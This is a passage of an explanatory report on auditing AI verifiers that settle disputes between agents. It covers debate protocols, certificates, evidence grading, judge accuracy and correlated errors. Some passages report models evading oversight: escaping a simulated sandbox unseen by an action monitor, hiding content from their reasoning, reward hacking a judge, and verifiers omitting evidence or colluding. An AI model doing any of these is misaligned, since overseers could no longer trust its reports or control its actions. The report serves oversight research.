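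*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. One debater breaks the claim into smaller ones. The other either disputes one of these or shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the first debater loses. Suppose the original claim is true if most of 99 research papers support it. If a debater says that 66 of them do, this is easy to check. If the original claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing the lie, and ten picks give about a 95% chance. The protocol doesn't allow a debater to argue that exactly 50 papers support the claim, because the debater may have lied about only one, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it.

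Li and colleagues measure the sensitivity of an argument by a number ρ. One well-chosen pick exposes a lie with probability at least 1/ρ, and in the example with 66 papers, ρ is about 4. If the debaters break claims down d times in a row, the probability is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/64, so about 190 debates would catch a liar with 95% probability. Checking every claim at the lowest level would mean checking 99³, or 970,299, claims. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for each question and not only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

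When every link in an argument has to hold, the argument's sensitivity, ρ, equals the number of links. If B's conclusion depended on ten links, ρ would be 10, because the only mistake could be in any one of them. This matters little for a short provenance chain, where the verifier can check every link, but it matters more for a long one.

These proofs also treat the judge's answers to the final small questions as correct by definition. A debate can therefore guarantee the conclusion that the judge's answers imply, but it can't correct a judge who gets those answers wrong. In the invoice case, A and B might narrow their dispute to whether the reference on a transfer identifies this invoice. If the verifier misreads the reference, the rest of the debate won't fix the mistake.

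### Does debate help a weaker judge in practice?

In experiments, debate sometimes helps a weaker judge and sometimes makes it worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of the same model criticised it, or agreed with it if it judged the solution correct. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the same judge also assessed solutions that the proposer defended without a critic.

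They measured accuracy with a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Adding a critic changed it as follows:

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt |
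| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two cases without a gain, it was about as good as the judge. The judge also had to check the criticism for itself. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases. With a critic, this share fell to 16% to 31%, because the model tended to summarise the criticism. Five pairs of models are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from general ability.

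In the three successful pairs, the judge became almost exactly as accurate as the critic, so the gain came from passing on the critic's knowledge. A company that could trust the critic might as well ask it directly. One independent criticism was enough, since the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it saw only the critic's opening statement or the further rounds of argument as well.

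In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared people with language models as judges of debates. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The human judges were not experts, and about half of them began with a false general belief about the topic. They chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterward.

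After debate, the share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements and answered questions, the share fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the percentages imply only about 92 judges, too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. The group also started below 50%, so some of the gain may be a recovery from an unlucky start. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, did better, at 65.3%, but letting people discuss the debate did not help.

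A verifier that can abstain could use the judges' confidence. Of all the human judges who read a debate on the question they then answered, including those who went on to discuss it, 61.3% were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, but this group made up only 27.6% of the total.

The results for language models varied. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to start with a true or false general belief. Debate then made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate if its belief was true, but lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% if the belief was false. So a debate may strengthen a verifier's existing mistake. None of these judges is among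 the strongest current models, and the models that started with the highest accuracy had little room to improve.

Debate may be more useful during training. A model rewarded for convincing a judge can learn to convince it of wrong answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic and earned rewards when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. More importantly, accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak for much longer.

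This worked only with a limit on the criticism's length. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer texts and won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. A 150-word limit prevented this, though Kenton and colleagues warn that it can also keep a critic from explaining a complicated mistake clearly. A verifier that hears from A and B could set a similar limit and ask each agent to name one thing the verifier can check. B's most useful argument would be the number of the transfer it believes paid the invoice.

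## What makes the verifier's own decision auditable?

Suppose the verifier looks up the transfer number that B supplied and decides that B is right, but six months later the supplier complains that the money never arrived. The decision is auditable if the stored records let an auditor work out how the verifier reached it without taking the verifier's word for anything important.

The auditor may want to know four things, and each needs a different kind of record:

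| Question | Record that answers it | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What did the verifier see? | Saved copies of every file and query result it opened, with versions and times | Whether it used them |
| What did it check? | The list of required checks, with the exact result of each | Whether the list was complete |
| Why did the evidence lead to this verdict? | The decision rule, if code applied one; otherwise notes written before the verdict, and reruns with altered evidence | Whether a model's stated reasons were its real ones |
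| Can someone reproduce the verdict? | The model's version, settings and instructions, with the saved inputs | Whether the verdict was right |

A company can have one of these records without the others. A full log of the files the verifier opened doesn't show which file decided the case, and a verdict that is the same on every rerun may still be wrong. Hashes and signed logs protect all these records from later changes, but they don't help if a record was never made.

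### How Agent-as-a-Verifier documents a verdict

*Agent-as-a-Verifier*, which Sun, Chen and colleagues published in November 2026, has one of the most detailed designs for such records. Its output is a certificate that contains the claims, the checks, the evidence and the verdict. The system produces it in five steps:

1. A model called the extractor rewrites the agent's run as a graph of claims, in which each claim points to the claims it depends on. Software ties every claim about a past tool call to a hash of that call and its result. The final claim is that the delivered work does what the task required. The extractor finishes before any check begins, so the results can't influence which claims the system tests.
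2. Another model, the compiler, lists the conditions for accepting the work. For the final claim it sees only the task and a description of the starting state. It doesn't see the agent's log, answer or files, so the agent can't narrow the goal to something it has already achieved, such as passing the tests that came with the task.
3. A critic attacks the list. It tries to describe a case in which every condition holds but the work is wrong, or one in which the work is right but fails a condition. The compiler can repair the list, but if an attack still stands after the last round, the claim stays unverified.
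4. For each condition, one model proposes a check, another runs it, and a third reviews whether the check was adequate and whether the run followed the proposal. The reviewer can order a rerun.
5. Ordinary code combines the results into a verdict. No model can award a pass, and a crash or a badly formatted answer never counts as evidence in the agent's favour.

The possible verdicts are "verified", "supported" (at least one condition rests on weaker evidence), "partial" (every check that ran succeeded, but at least one could not run), "unverified" and "refuted". An auditor who disagrees with a verdict can find the condition that determined it and rerun that condition's check.

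Each condition also specifies what kind of evidence can settle it. Record evidence is enough for a claim about what the agent did, but a claim about the world needs direct evidence to confirm or refute it. If only record evidence supports the final claim, the code returns "unverified", however convincing the log looks.

This rule would help with the invoice. A's and B's logs are both record evidence, so neither could settle whether the company had paid by Wednesday. The compiler would write its conditions from that question alone, before seeing the two reports.

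Sun and colleagues tested the system on 89 computer tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. For each task, the system had to rank five recorded attempts and put a successful one first. For comparison, a scoring judge built on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the logs and scored the attempts without inspecting the results. Only 36 tasks had both successful and failed attempts. All five attempts succeeded on another 50 tasks, so any method would get those right, and all five failed on the remaining three.

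| Method | All 89 tasks | 36 contested tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring judge, same model | 74 | 24 |
| Best published scoring setup, different model | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | 80 | 30 |

The lead over the best scoring setup is only about two tasks, and the counting method may explain some of it. A method got credit if a successful attempt was among those tied for first place, and a system that sorts attempts into a few verdicts probably produces more ties than one that gives decimal scores. Each certificate also takes tens of minutes to make, while the scoring judge needs a few seconds per comparison.

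The certificate's advantage for an auditor is larger than these figures show. The scoring judge gave 139 of 180 attempts on the contested tasks a score between 0.45 and 0.55, and an auditor has nothing to examine to find out why one attempt got 0.51 and another 0.49.

In one case, the certificate showed a fault that the benchmark's own tests had missed. The task was to find a particular vector for small matrices faster than a standard program does. One attempt used a shortcut for two-by-two matrices and passed the benchmark. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix, with entries of very different sizes, for which a rounding error made the shortcut fail. The certificate includes that matrix, so anyone auditing the decision can run the program on it and see the failure without having to trust the verifier's model.

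### Where the certificate still depends on a model

Code computes the verdict, but its inputs come from models, which extract the claims, interpret the task, choose the checks and review the evidence. A mistake in any of these steps can produce a certificate that looks sound but has the wrong verdict.

The system missed six of the 36 contested tasks. In two, it accepted a failed attempt after comparing the work with files that the agent had changed. In two others, it read one clause of the task too literally and rejected the only successful attempt. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks, in one case because they needed an image model that the test environment could not run.

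In the invoice case, too, the verifier might compare an agent's work with that agent's own files. If B had already marked the invoice as paid in the ledger, a verifier that rechecked the ledger would find "paid" and count it as direct evidence. The audit record therefore has to show who last changed a source as well as what it contained.

Sun and colleagues also replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Terra on some tasks where they had already found errors. In one task, the agent had to rank documents by similarity and deliver the fifth, but it ranked them wrongly. Luna used the agent's own ranking as the reference and verified the wrong answer. Terra reported only what it could observe, which was the ranking in the log and the contents of the file, and gave the verdict "partial". But both models accepted a database they had checked only against the agent's own repaired copy.

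The roles were less separate in the tests than in the design. The test software limited each role's tools mainly through written instructions, although it cut off network access for the roles that handled evidence. The same model filled all six roles, so one misunderstanding could affect several of them. A company that wants to rely on the separation should enforce it in software and record which tools each role used.

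### The verdict record in RAILS

A more compact record appears in a proposed protocol for payments between AI agents. de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, describe a panel of verifiers that decides whether an agent did the work it was hired for. They work at Evolutionairy AI, a company, and the protocol is their own design. Each verifier returns:

- a verdict, which can be pass, fail, abstain or disputed
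- its confidence, from 0 to 1
- the evidence it relied on
- an estimate of any loss
- its role, such as policy checker or human arbiter

The final decision keeps every verifier's record, so an auditor can see who dissented or abstained.

The list of evidence matters most, because the protocol grades each item. An agent's unverified account of its own work has the lowest grade, and the same account with the agent's signature ranks just above it. A signed statement from a witness and a receipt from an outside system with no stake in the outcome rank next, though the protocol doesn't rank these two against each other. An attestation from protected hardware is stronger than either, and a cryptographic proof is the strongest. A verdict has the grade of its weakest piece of evidence, and it doesn't count if that grade is below a minimum the parties agreed on in advance.

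de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested this on 180 invented cases, using nine language models as judges. When the only evidence was the agent's own report, the judges approved between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work. The four models that approved none of it approved at most half of the legitimate work. With a minimum grade in place, no defective work got through. But this result follows almost directly from the rule, which excludes an honest agent's bare report along with a dishonest one's. It also excludes an informal note that correctly points out a defect, in which case the protocol declines to decide.

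### When a verifier misstates its evidence

The protocol relies on verifiers to report their evidence honestly. A verifier could claim to have read a bank receipt that it never opened, or leave out a weak source that influenced its decision. de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan point out that the resulting record looks normal, with a plausible verdict and a valid signature.

The weakest-item rule may even encourage a verifier to omit evidence. Suppose the company requires at least an outside receipt for any payment above 10,000 euros, and the verifier relies on both the bank's response to its query and B's unsigned summary. Its verdict counts only if it doesn't list the summary, so a verifier with any stake in settling the case would have a reason to leave it out.

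The proposed defences are to rotate verifiers between cases, audit a sample of their declarations, and watch for verifiers whose verdicts drift from those of their peers. All three detect patterns over many cases and can miss a single false declaration. In a simulation where verifiers colluded, detection took a median of about 547 rounds at a 2% audit rate and about 46 rounds at 40%. If a round is one dispute, a company with ten disputes a week would need about a year to detect the collusion at the lower rate.

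A company that runs its own verifier can have the surrounding software log every file and query result the verifier opens, instead of relying on the verifier to list them. The company can then check whether the verifier cited a source it never opened or left out one it had opened. The log still doesn't show which sources the verifier relied on, because a model can open ten files and base its decision on one.

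### Does the verifier's written reasoning explain its decision?

The verifier's written explanation is the obvious place to look for that information. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually led to the decision. An unfaithful explanation can still be sensible and persuasive, so it is hard to detect by reading.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this indirectly. Language models acted as judges, comparing two summaries of the same document, one from an older program that extracts sentences and one from a language model. The judges saw the summaries without labels, with correct labels, with the labels swapped, or with official-looking badges that carried no information. In another condition, they saw the swapped labels first and then the correct ones. The summaries never changed, so a judge that relied only on the texts should have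 given the same ranking and much the same explanation each time.

The judges' decisions and explanations shifted substantially with the labels and badges. Extra length and a confident tone also swayed them, even between identical summaries. Tapwal and colleagues separately measured how explanations changed when the verdict stayed the same, since a judge may keep its verdict but adjust its reasons to suit the label. They also cite earlier studies in which models used a hint to reach an answer but didn't mention the hint in their written reasoning. A verifier might likewise side with A because A is labelled the "senior finance agent", then write only about the reliability of ledgers.

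In their remedy, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, citing passages from the source, and the system locks the notes. The judge then scores the candidates from the notes alone, and the scores determine the ranking. This made the judges much less sensitive to labels. The locked notes also give the auditor a dated record from before the verdict. The judge still chooses what to put in the notes, so they can be accurate but one-sided.

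### Models that reason without writing it down

A verifier's written reasoning may also be getting less informative as models improve. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran on new models before release. They found that many of the properties that let an observer catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

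A verifier's decision is auditable partly because the verifier needs to write down its reasoning to reach it. According to a Chinese news report on the December findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests managed only problems estimated to take about six minutes. Ward, Gould and Woodruff's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also finds that the length of task that models can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year.

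A clerk could probably settle the invoice dispute in a few minutes, so a current model may well be able to reach a verdict before it writes a word, although bookkeeping is different from competition mathematics. Its explanation could then justify a decision it had already made, and a reader couldn't tell this from the text.

The institute also asked models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were told to do this, the tests don't show how often a model would do it unprompted.

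A log of actions does not fully replace a record of the reasoning. In another of the institute's tests, models tried to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. A verifier in an ordinary business dispute is not instructed to break out of its environment, but the result suggests that a log of tool calls may not show everything important.

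The verifier's written reasoning is still worth keeping. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning does far better than one that sees only its actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. If a verifier writes that B's summary "asks me to mark this invoice as paid", the auditor learns of a hidden instruction that the list of opened files would not have shown. But if the reasoning mentions no such instruction, that is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

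### Testing an explanation by changing the facts

An auditor can test a verifier's stated reason by changing the fact it cites and running the case again. If the verifier says it decided for B because of Tuesday's transfer, the auditor removes the transfer from a copy of the saved bank data. The verdict should then change to "A is right". If it doesn't, the transfer did not decide the case. The auditor should run both versions several times, since a language model's verdict can also change by chance.

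*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) shows why this is better than asking another model whether the reasons look correct. It examines language models' explanations of why a system had denied a request. Many requests were denied for several reasons at once, so an explanation could name a true reason and still mislead someone who fixed only that one. Three model judges each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5.

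When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. But given one explanation that would have helped the person and one that would not, a judge rated the helpful one higher only 56% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the judges were asked instead whether changing exactly the named facts would get the request approved, this figure rose to 97% for GPT-6 Luna and 92% for Gemma-4-31B, but only 67% for Qwen3.8-27B. Identifying the reliable judges required an exact check against the system's rules, so when an auditor can rerun the case, doing so is safer than relying on a judge.

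### Do verdicts survive a shortened record?

Full logs are long, and companies often shorten them before anyone reads them. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, a November study, measured what this does to verdicts. They took 2,203 cases from four sets of recorded agent runs, most of them single runs and the rest pairs to compare. Seven models judged each case from the original log and then from three shortened versions:

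- one that showed several steps as a single larger action
- one that hid the steps a sub-agent had taken and showed only what it returned
- one that replaced an early part of the history with a marker

The runs, questions and correct answers stayed the same. Among verdicts that had been right on the original log, 31.0% became wrong or unusable when steps in the log were merged into larger actions, 30.9% when a sub-agent's work was hidden, and 20.3% when the history was cut.

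These averages combine two kinds of failure. The table shows the effect of merging steps on three ways of judging, as shares of the verdicts that each had originally got right:

| How the verifier worked | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judged directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Named its evidence and asked whether it was sufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Did the same, then audited its own judgment | 9.4% | 39.9% |

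The direct verifier looks the most robust if all failures count equally, but it made the most wrong decisions. The verifier that named its evidence usually noticed that something was missing. By these figures, it is the better choice if a wrong verdict is more than about four and a half times as harmful as a case left open. This comparison is rough because each method started from a different set of correct verdicts.

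The version with a hidden sub-agent closely resembles B's side of the invoice dispute, and "undecided" is a reasonable verdict on such a record. Sheshanarayana and Goli also tested verifiers that could ask for the missing steps. When the log hid a sub-agent's work, 23.6% of these verifiers' correct verdicts still failed, so being able to ask doesn't ensure that a verifier asks for the right thing.

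Restoring the missing steps recovered 85.5% of the failed verdicts and spoiled only 5.2% of those that had survived the shortening. In a smaller test with two of the models, the researchers varied how much they restored. Restoring the full steps recovered 74% to 83% of failures, while restoring only a list of the actions and tools, without their inputs or results, recovered 34% to 54%. Asking again with the same shortened log recovered 23% to 33%, so some of the original failures probably came from ordinary variation between runs rather than missing evidence.

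An auditor who receives a summary of the verifier's work is in the same position as a verifier with a shortened log. A company can give the auditor a short record to read first, but every line should link to the full query and result.

### A sample audit record

For the invoice, the short record might look like this. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Had the company paid this invoice, for 48,000 euros, by the end of Wednesday? |
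| Disputed answers | A: unpaid. B: paid. Saved copies of both reports attached |
| Verifier | Model name and version, settings, full instructions, version of the decision code |
| Checks fixed before reading the reports | Search the bank account for payments towards this invoice up to the end of Wednesday; find out when the ledger last imported bank data |
| Sources opened, from the software's log | Bank account, ledger, A's report, B's report, the sub-agent's unsigned summary |
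| Bank result (direct evidence) | One transfer of 48,000 euros on Tuesday at 14:12. Full response attached |
| Ledger result (direct evidence) | Last import on Monday at 18:00, so the ledger cannot show Tuesday's transfer |
| Question left to a model | Does the reference on the transfer identify this invoice? Yes, confidence 0.96. Notes locked before the verdict |
| Evidence declared | Bank response only |
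| Rule applied by code | A transfer of the full amount, matched to this invoice, means "paid" |
| Verdict | B is right |
| Test with altered evidence | Transfer removed: A is right, in five runs out of five |
| Reproduction | Same saved inputs: B is right, in five runs out of five |
| Not checked | Whether the bank later reversed the transfer; how the sub-agent produced its summary |

The auditor handling the supplier's complaint could go straight to the last row. The verdict was about Wednesday, so it doesn't rule out that a transfer sent on Tuesday bounced on Thursday. The record also shows that only one step depended on a model's judgment. The auditor can check that step by reading the reference on the transfer, and can ignore the confidence figure, which is only the model's estimate of its own reliability.

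After the provider changes or withdraws the model, the auditor can no longer repeat the model call exactly, but can still rerun the decision code on the model's saved answer and the saved bank response.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires records of this kind for high-risk AI systems. These systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to trace how they worked and to spot risks. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. High-risk systems include those used for certain listed purposes, such as hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness, and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products.

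The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, and most of its high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under that timetable, the logging duties do not yet apply.

Even then, a verifier that settles disputes about supplier invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but one that chose between two agents' assessments of a job applicant probably would. The logging rules mainly cover events, so a log of what the verifier opened and did might satisfy them without showing why it made its decision. Six months is also a short time to keep records about an invoice, since a supplier can often pursue an unpaid bill for years. The company would do better to keep the audit record for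 as long as it keeps the invoice.

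## How often are verifiers wrong, and do they share the errors of the agents they judge?

Suppose A and B each answer 90% of a company's yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. They disagree in the remaining 18%, where exactly one is right. A verifier that picks the right agent in 80% of these disputes adds 14.4 percentage points to the 81, so the company gets the right answer in 95.4% of cases.

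A verifier can also add nothing. Each agent is right in half of the disputes, so a verifier that sides with A in nine disputes out of ten, whatever the evidence, gets 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 = 9 of the 18 points. The total is 90%, the same as the company would get from A alone or from settling disputes with a coin flip. When the agents are equally good, a verifier is useful only if it is right in more than half of the disputes. If one agent has the better record, the verifier has to do better than always siding with that agent.

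The 1% of cases in which both agents are wrong never reach the verifier, because two wrong agents give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. This share is small if the agents' errors are independent, but it grows if they tend to fail on the same questions. A verifier used only when agents disagree can't correct these errors.

### How well do models choose between two answers?

The usual test is *JudgeBench* (2024), a set of 350 pairs of answers to hard questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Only one answer in each pair is correct. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), even GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing when the test was new.

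Recent models do far better. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models in March and April 2026. The table shows some of their results, including how often a judge changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places:

| Judge | Right | Changed its verdict after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 2.2% |
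| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 86.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5% | 36.7% |

The top two figures are probably a little too high. Norman and colleagues also give a score that corrects for lucky guesses, and on that score Claude Opus 4.6 is ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two measures are consistent only if the percentages exclude cases where the judge declared a tie. If those count as errors, Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 94% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 92%. On the other hand, the researchers switched off or minimized the models' extended reasoning, and stronger models have appeared since.

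Small models remain poor judges of correctness. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) trained two judges, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 31,340 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. On JudgeBench, the smaller judge's accuracy rose only from 56.5% to 57.2% and the larger one's from 60.2% to 62.1%. Training on people's preferences seems to barely improve a judge's ability to identify correct answers. The models' stated confidence was also a weak guide to whether their verdicts were correct. A signal from the models' internal activity was a better guide, but a company can use it only with a model it runs itself.

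Verifiers have to judge agents' tool calls as well as their text, and even good models seem to reach a limit when judging tool calls. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compared judges' verdicts on tool calls with reference verdicts. On hard cases where the judge could not see the correct sequence of calls, agreement was between 77% and 82% for every judge. Seeing the correct sequence lowered agreement for some judges, by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4, perhaps because they penalised agents that had reached the goal by another route.

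Verifiers can also be too lenient when reasoning skips steps. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports that three models gave too much credit to reasoning after researchers deleted steps from the middle. B's argument in the invoice dispute has this kind of gap.

JudgeBench is also easier than a real dispute in one respect, because one of its two answers is always right. It doesn't penalize a judge for always picking a winner, but such a judge would be wrong in every dispute where neither agent is right.

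### Answer order, length and instructions

If a verifier changes its verdict when the two answers swap places, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. GPT-4o-mini changed 38% of its verdicts, so at least 19% of its verdicts across both orders were wrong. The average for the 17 models tested was 17.3%.

Repeating the same question doesn't expose a verifier's preference for one position. Qwen 3 8B gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts when it saw the same pair again in the same order, yet it favoured one position more strongly than any other model in the study. Norman and colleagues call this the consistency–bias paradox. The sample audit record for the invoice included five identical reruns, but a verifier that always preferred the first report would pass that check. The company should therefore run each case in both orders, as SCOPE does, and treat a changed verdict as "undecided". A stable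 verdict can still be wrong. GPT-5.4 changed only 10.5% of its verdicts but got 18.8% wrong.

Answer length hardly mattered in this study. For all 21 models, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. This is hard to reconcile with Kenton and colleagues' debate training and Shen and Yao's disputes, where judges favoured longer arguments. Norman and colleagues measured length bias on ordinary chatbot answers with a single set of instructions. The bias may be stronger when a model learns to exploit a judge or writes pages of reasoning.

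Changing a judge's instructions can change the kind of mistakes it makes without making it more accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges decided whether answers were accurate. They were right 96.6% of the time with the shortest instructions and 96.0% with the longest. But they were too lenient in 81.3% of their errors with the shortest instructions, compared with 52.4% with the longest. Lenient errors fell from about 330 to 249, while overly strict ones rose from about 76 to 226. The accuracy figures don't show this shift, which matters a great deal to a company that would rather chase an invoice that has already been paid than pay one twice.

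The high overall accuracy in that study also comes from easy cases. On items labelled ambiguous, the judges were right only 62% to 66% of the time. Of the 406 errors they made with the short instructions, 359 were on these items. Disputes between two good agents probably include many such items.

A company can't choose a verifier from a general ranking. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked near the top on both.

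### Finding the agent and the step at fault

Models are much worse at finding where an agent system went wrong than at choosing between two finished answers. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When, which contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The task is to name the decisive error and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

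Three methods used a model to find the mistake in a log. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw. In the third, it searched by bisection, repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent that made the mistake and 14.2% for naming the step. On longer, more realistic logs from a hand-built system, no method found the step more than 8.77% of the time.

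A model that searches a log by repeatedly halving it can choose the wrong half, because it has no hashes to prevent this as the referee in refereed delegation does. If it chose the right half 80% of the time, it would find the right step in a 32-step log, after five rounds, only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time.

People find the task hard too. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours on the annotations and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. Several agents often make mistakes in the same run, and it can be a matter of opinion which mistake was decisive, so some of the models' answers that were counted as errors may be defensible.

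Newer methods have improved on these results. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a method that tracks how a mistake spreads from step to step. It finds the faulty step more often than earlier methods on both parts of Who&When, but every method the paper tested was still much worse at identifying the faulty step than the responsible agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also describes models that are simply prompted as performing poorly, and investigates whether they contain information about the mistake that is missing from their answers.

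A verifier in a dispute has an easier job than this because it can compare two logs and can often settle the question by checking the bank account, without knowing which step failed. But when it also explains *why* B was wrong, the company should trust the explanation less than the verdict.

### Why independent work produces the same mistakes

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Engineers had hoped to make software safer by running such versions together and choosing the output by vote. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Each version was right on more than 99% of them, but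 at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independent errors would produce. Different programmers had made mistakes at the same difficult points.

Language models have more in common than those students did, since they learn from much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company were more alike, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If this trend continues, better agents will have fewer disputes,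 but a larger share of their remaining errors will go undisputed.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for overlapping sources, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones.

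The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. They gave a unanimous answer on 319 pairs, which was right on 90.9% of them and wrong on the other 29. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

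Some of these errors may be differences of interpretation. The panel's most common shared mistake was to report a contradiction where most people saw none, and a strict reader could defend some of those answers. Several of the models were also old by current standards. But Kohli found nearly the same number of effective votes on two other sets of sentences and on a test of choosing the better of two answers.

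Applied to the agents from the opening calculation, these correlations change the result considerably. If A and B are each right 90% of the time and their errors have a correlation of φ, both are wrong in

0.01 + 0.09φ

of cases. The pairs of models in Kohli's panel had correlations from 0.16 to 0.60, which would give:

| Correlation | Both wrong, no dispute | Disputes | Total, verifier right on 80% | Total, perfect verifier |
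|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
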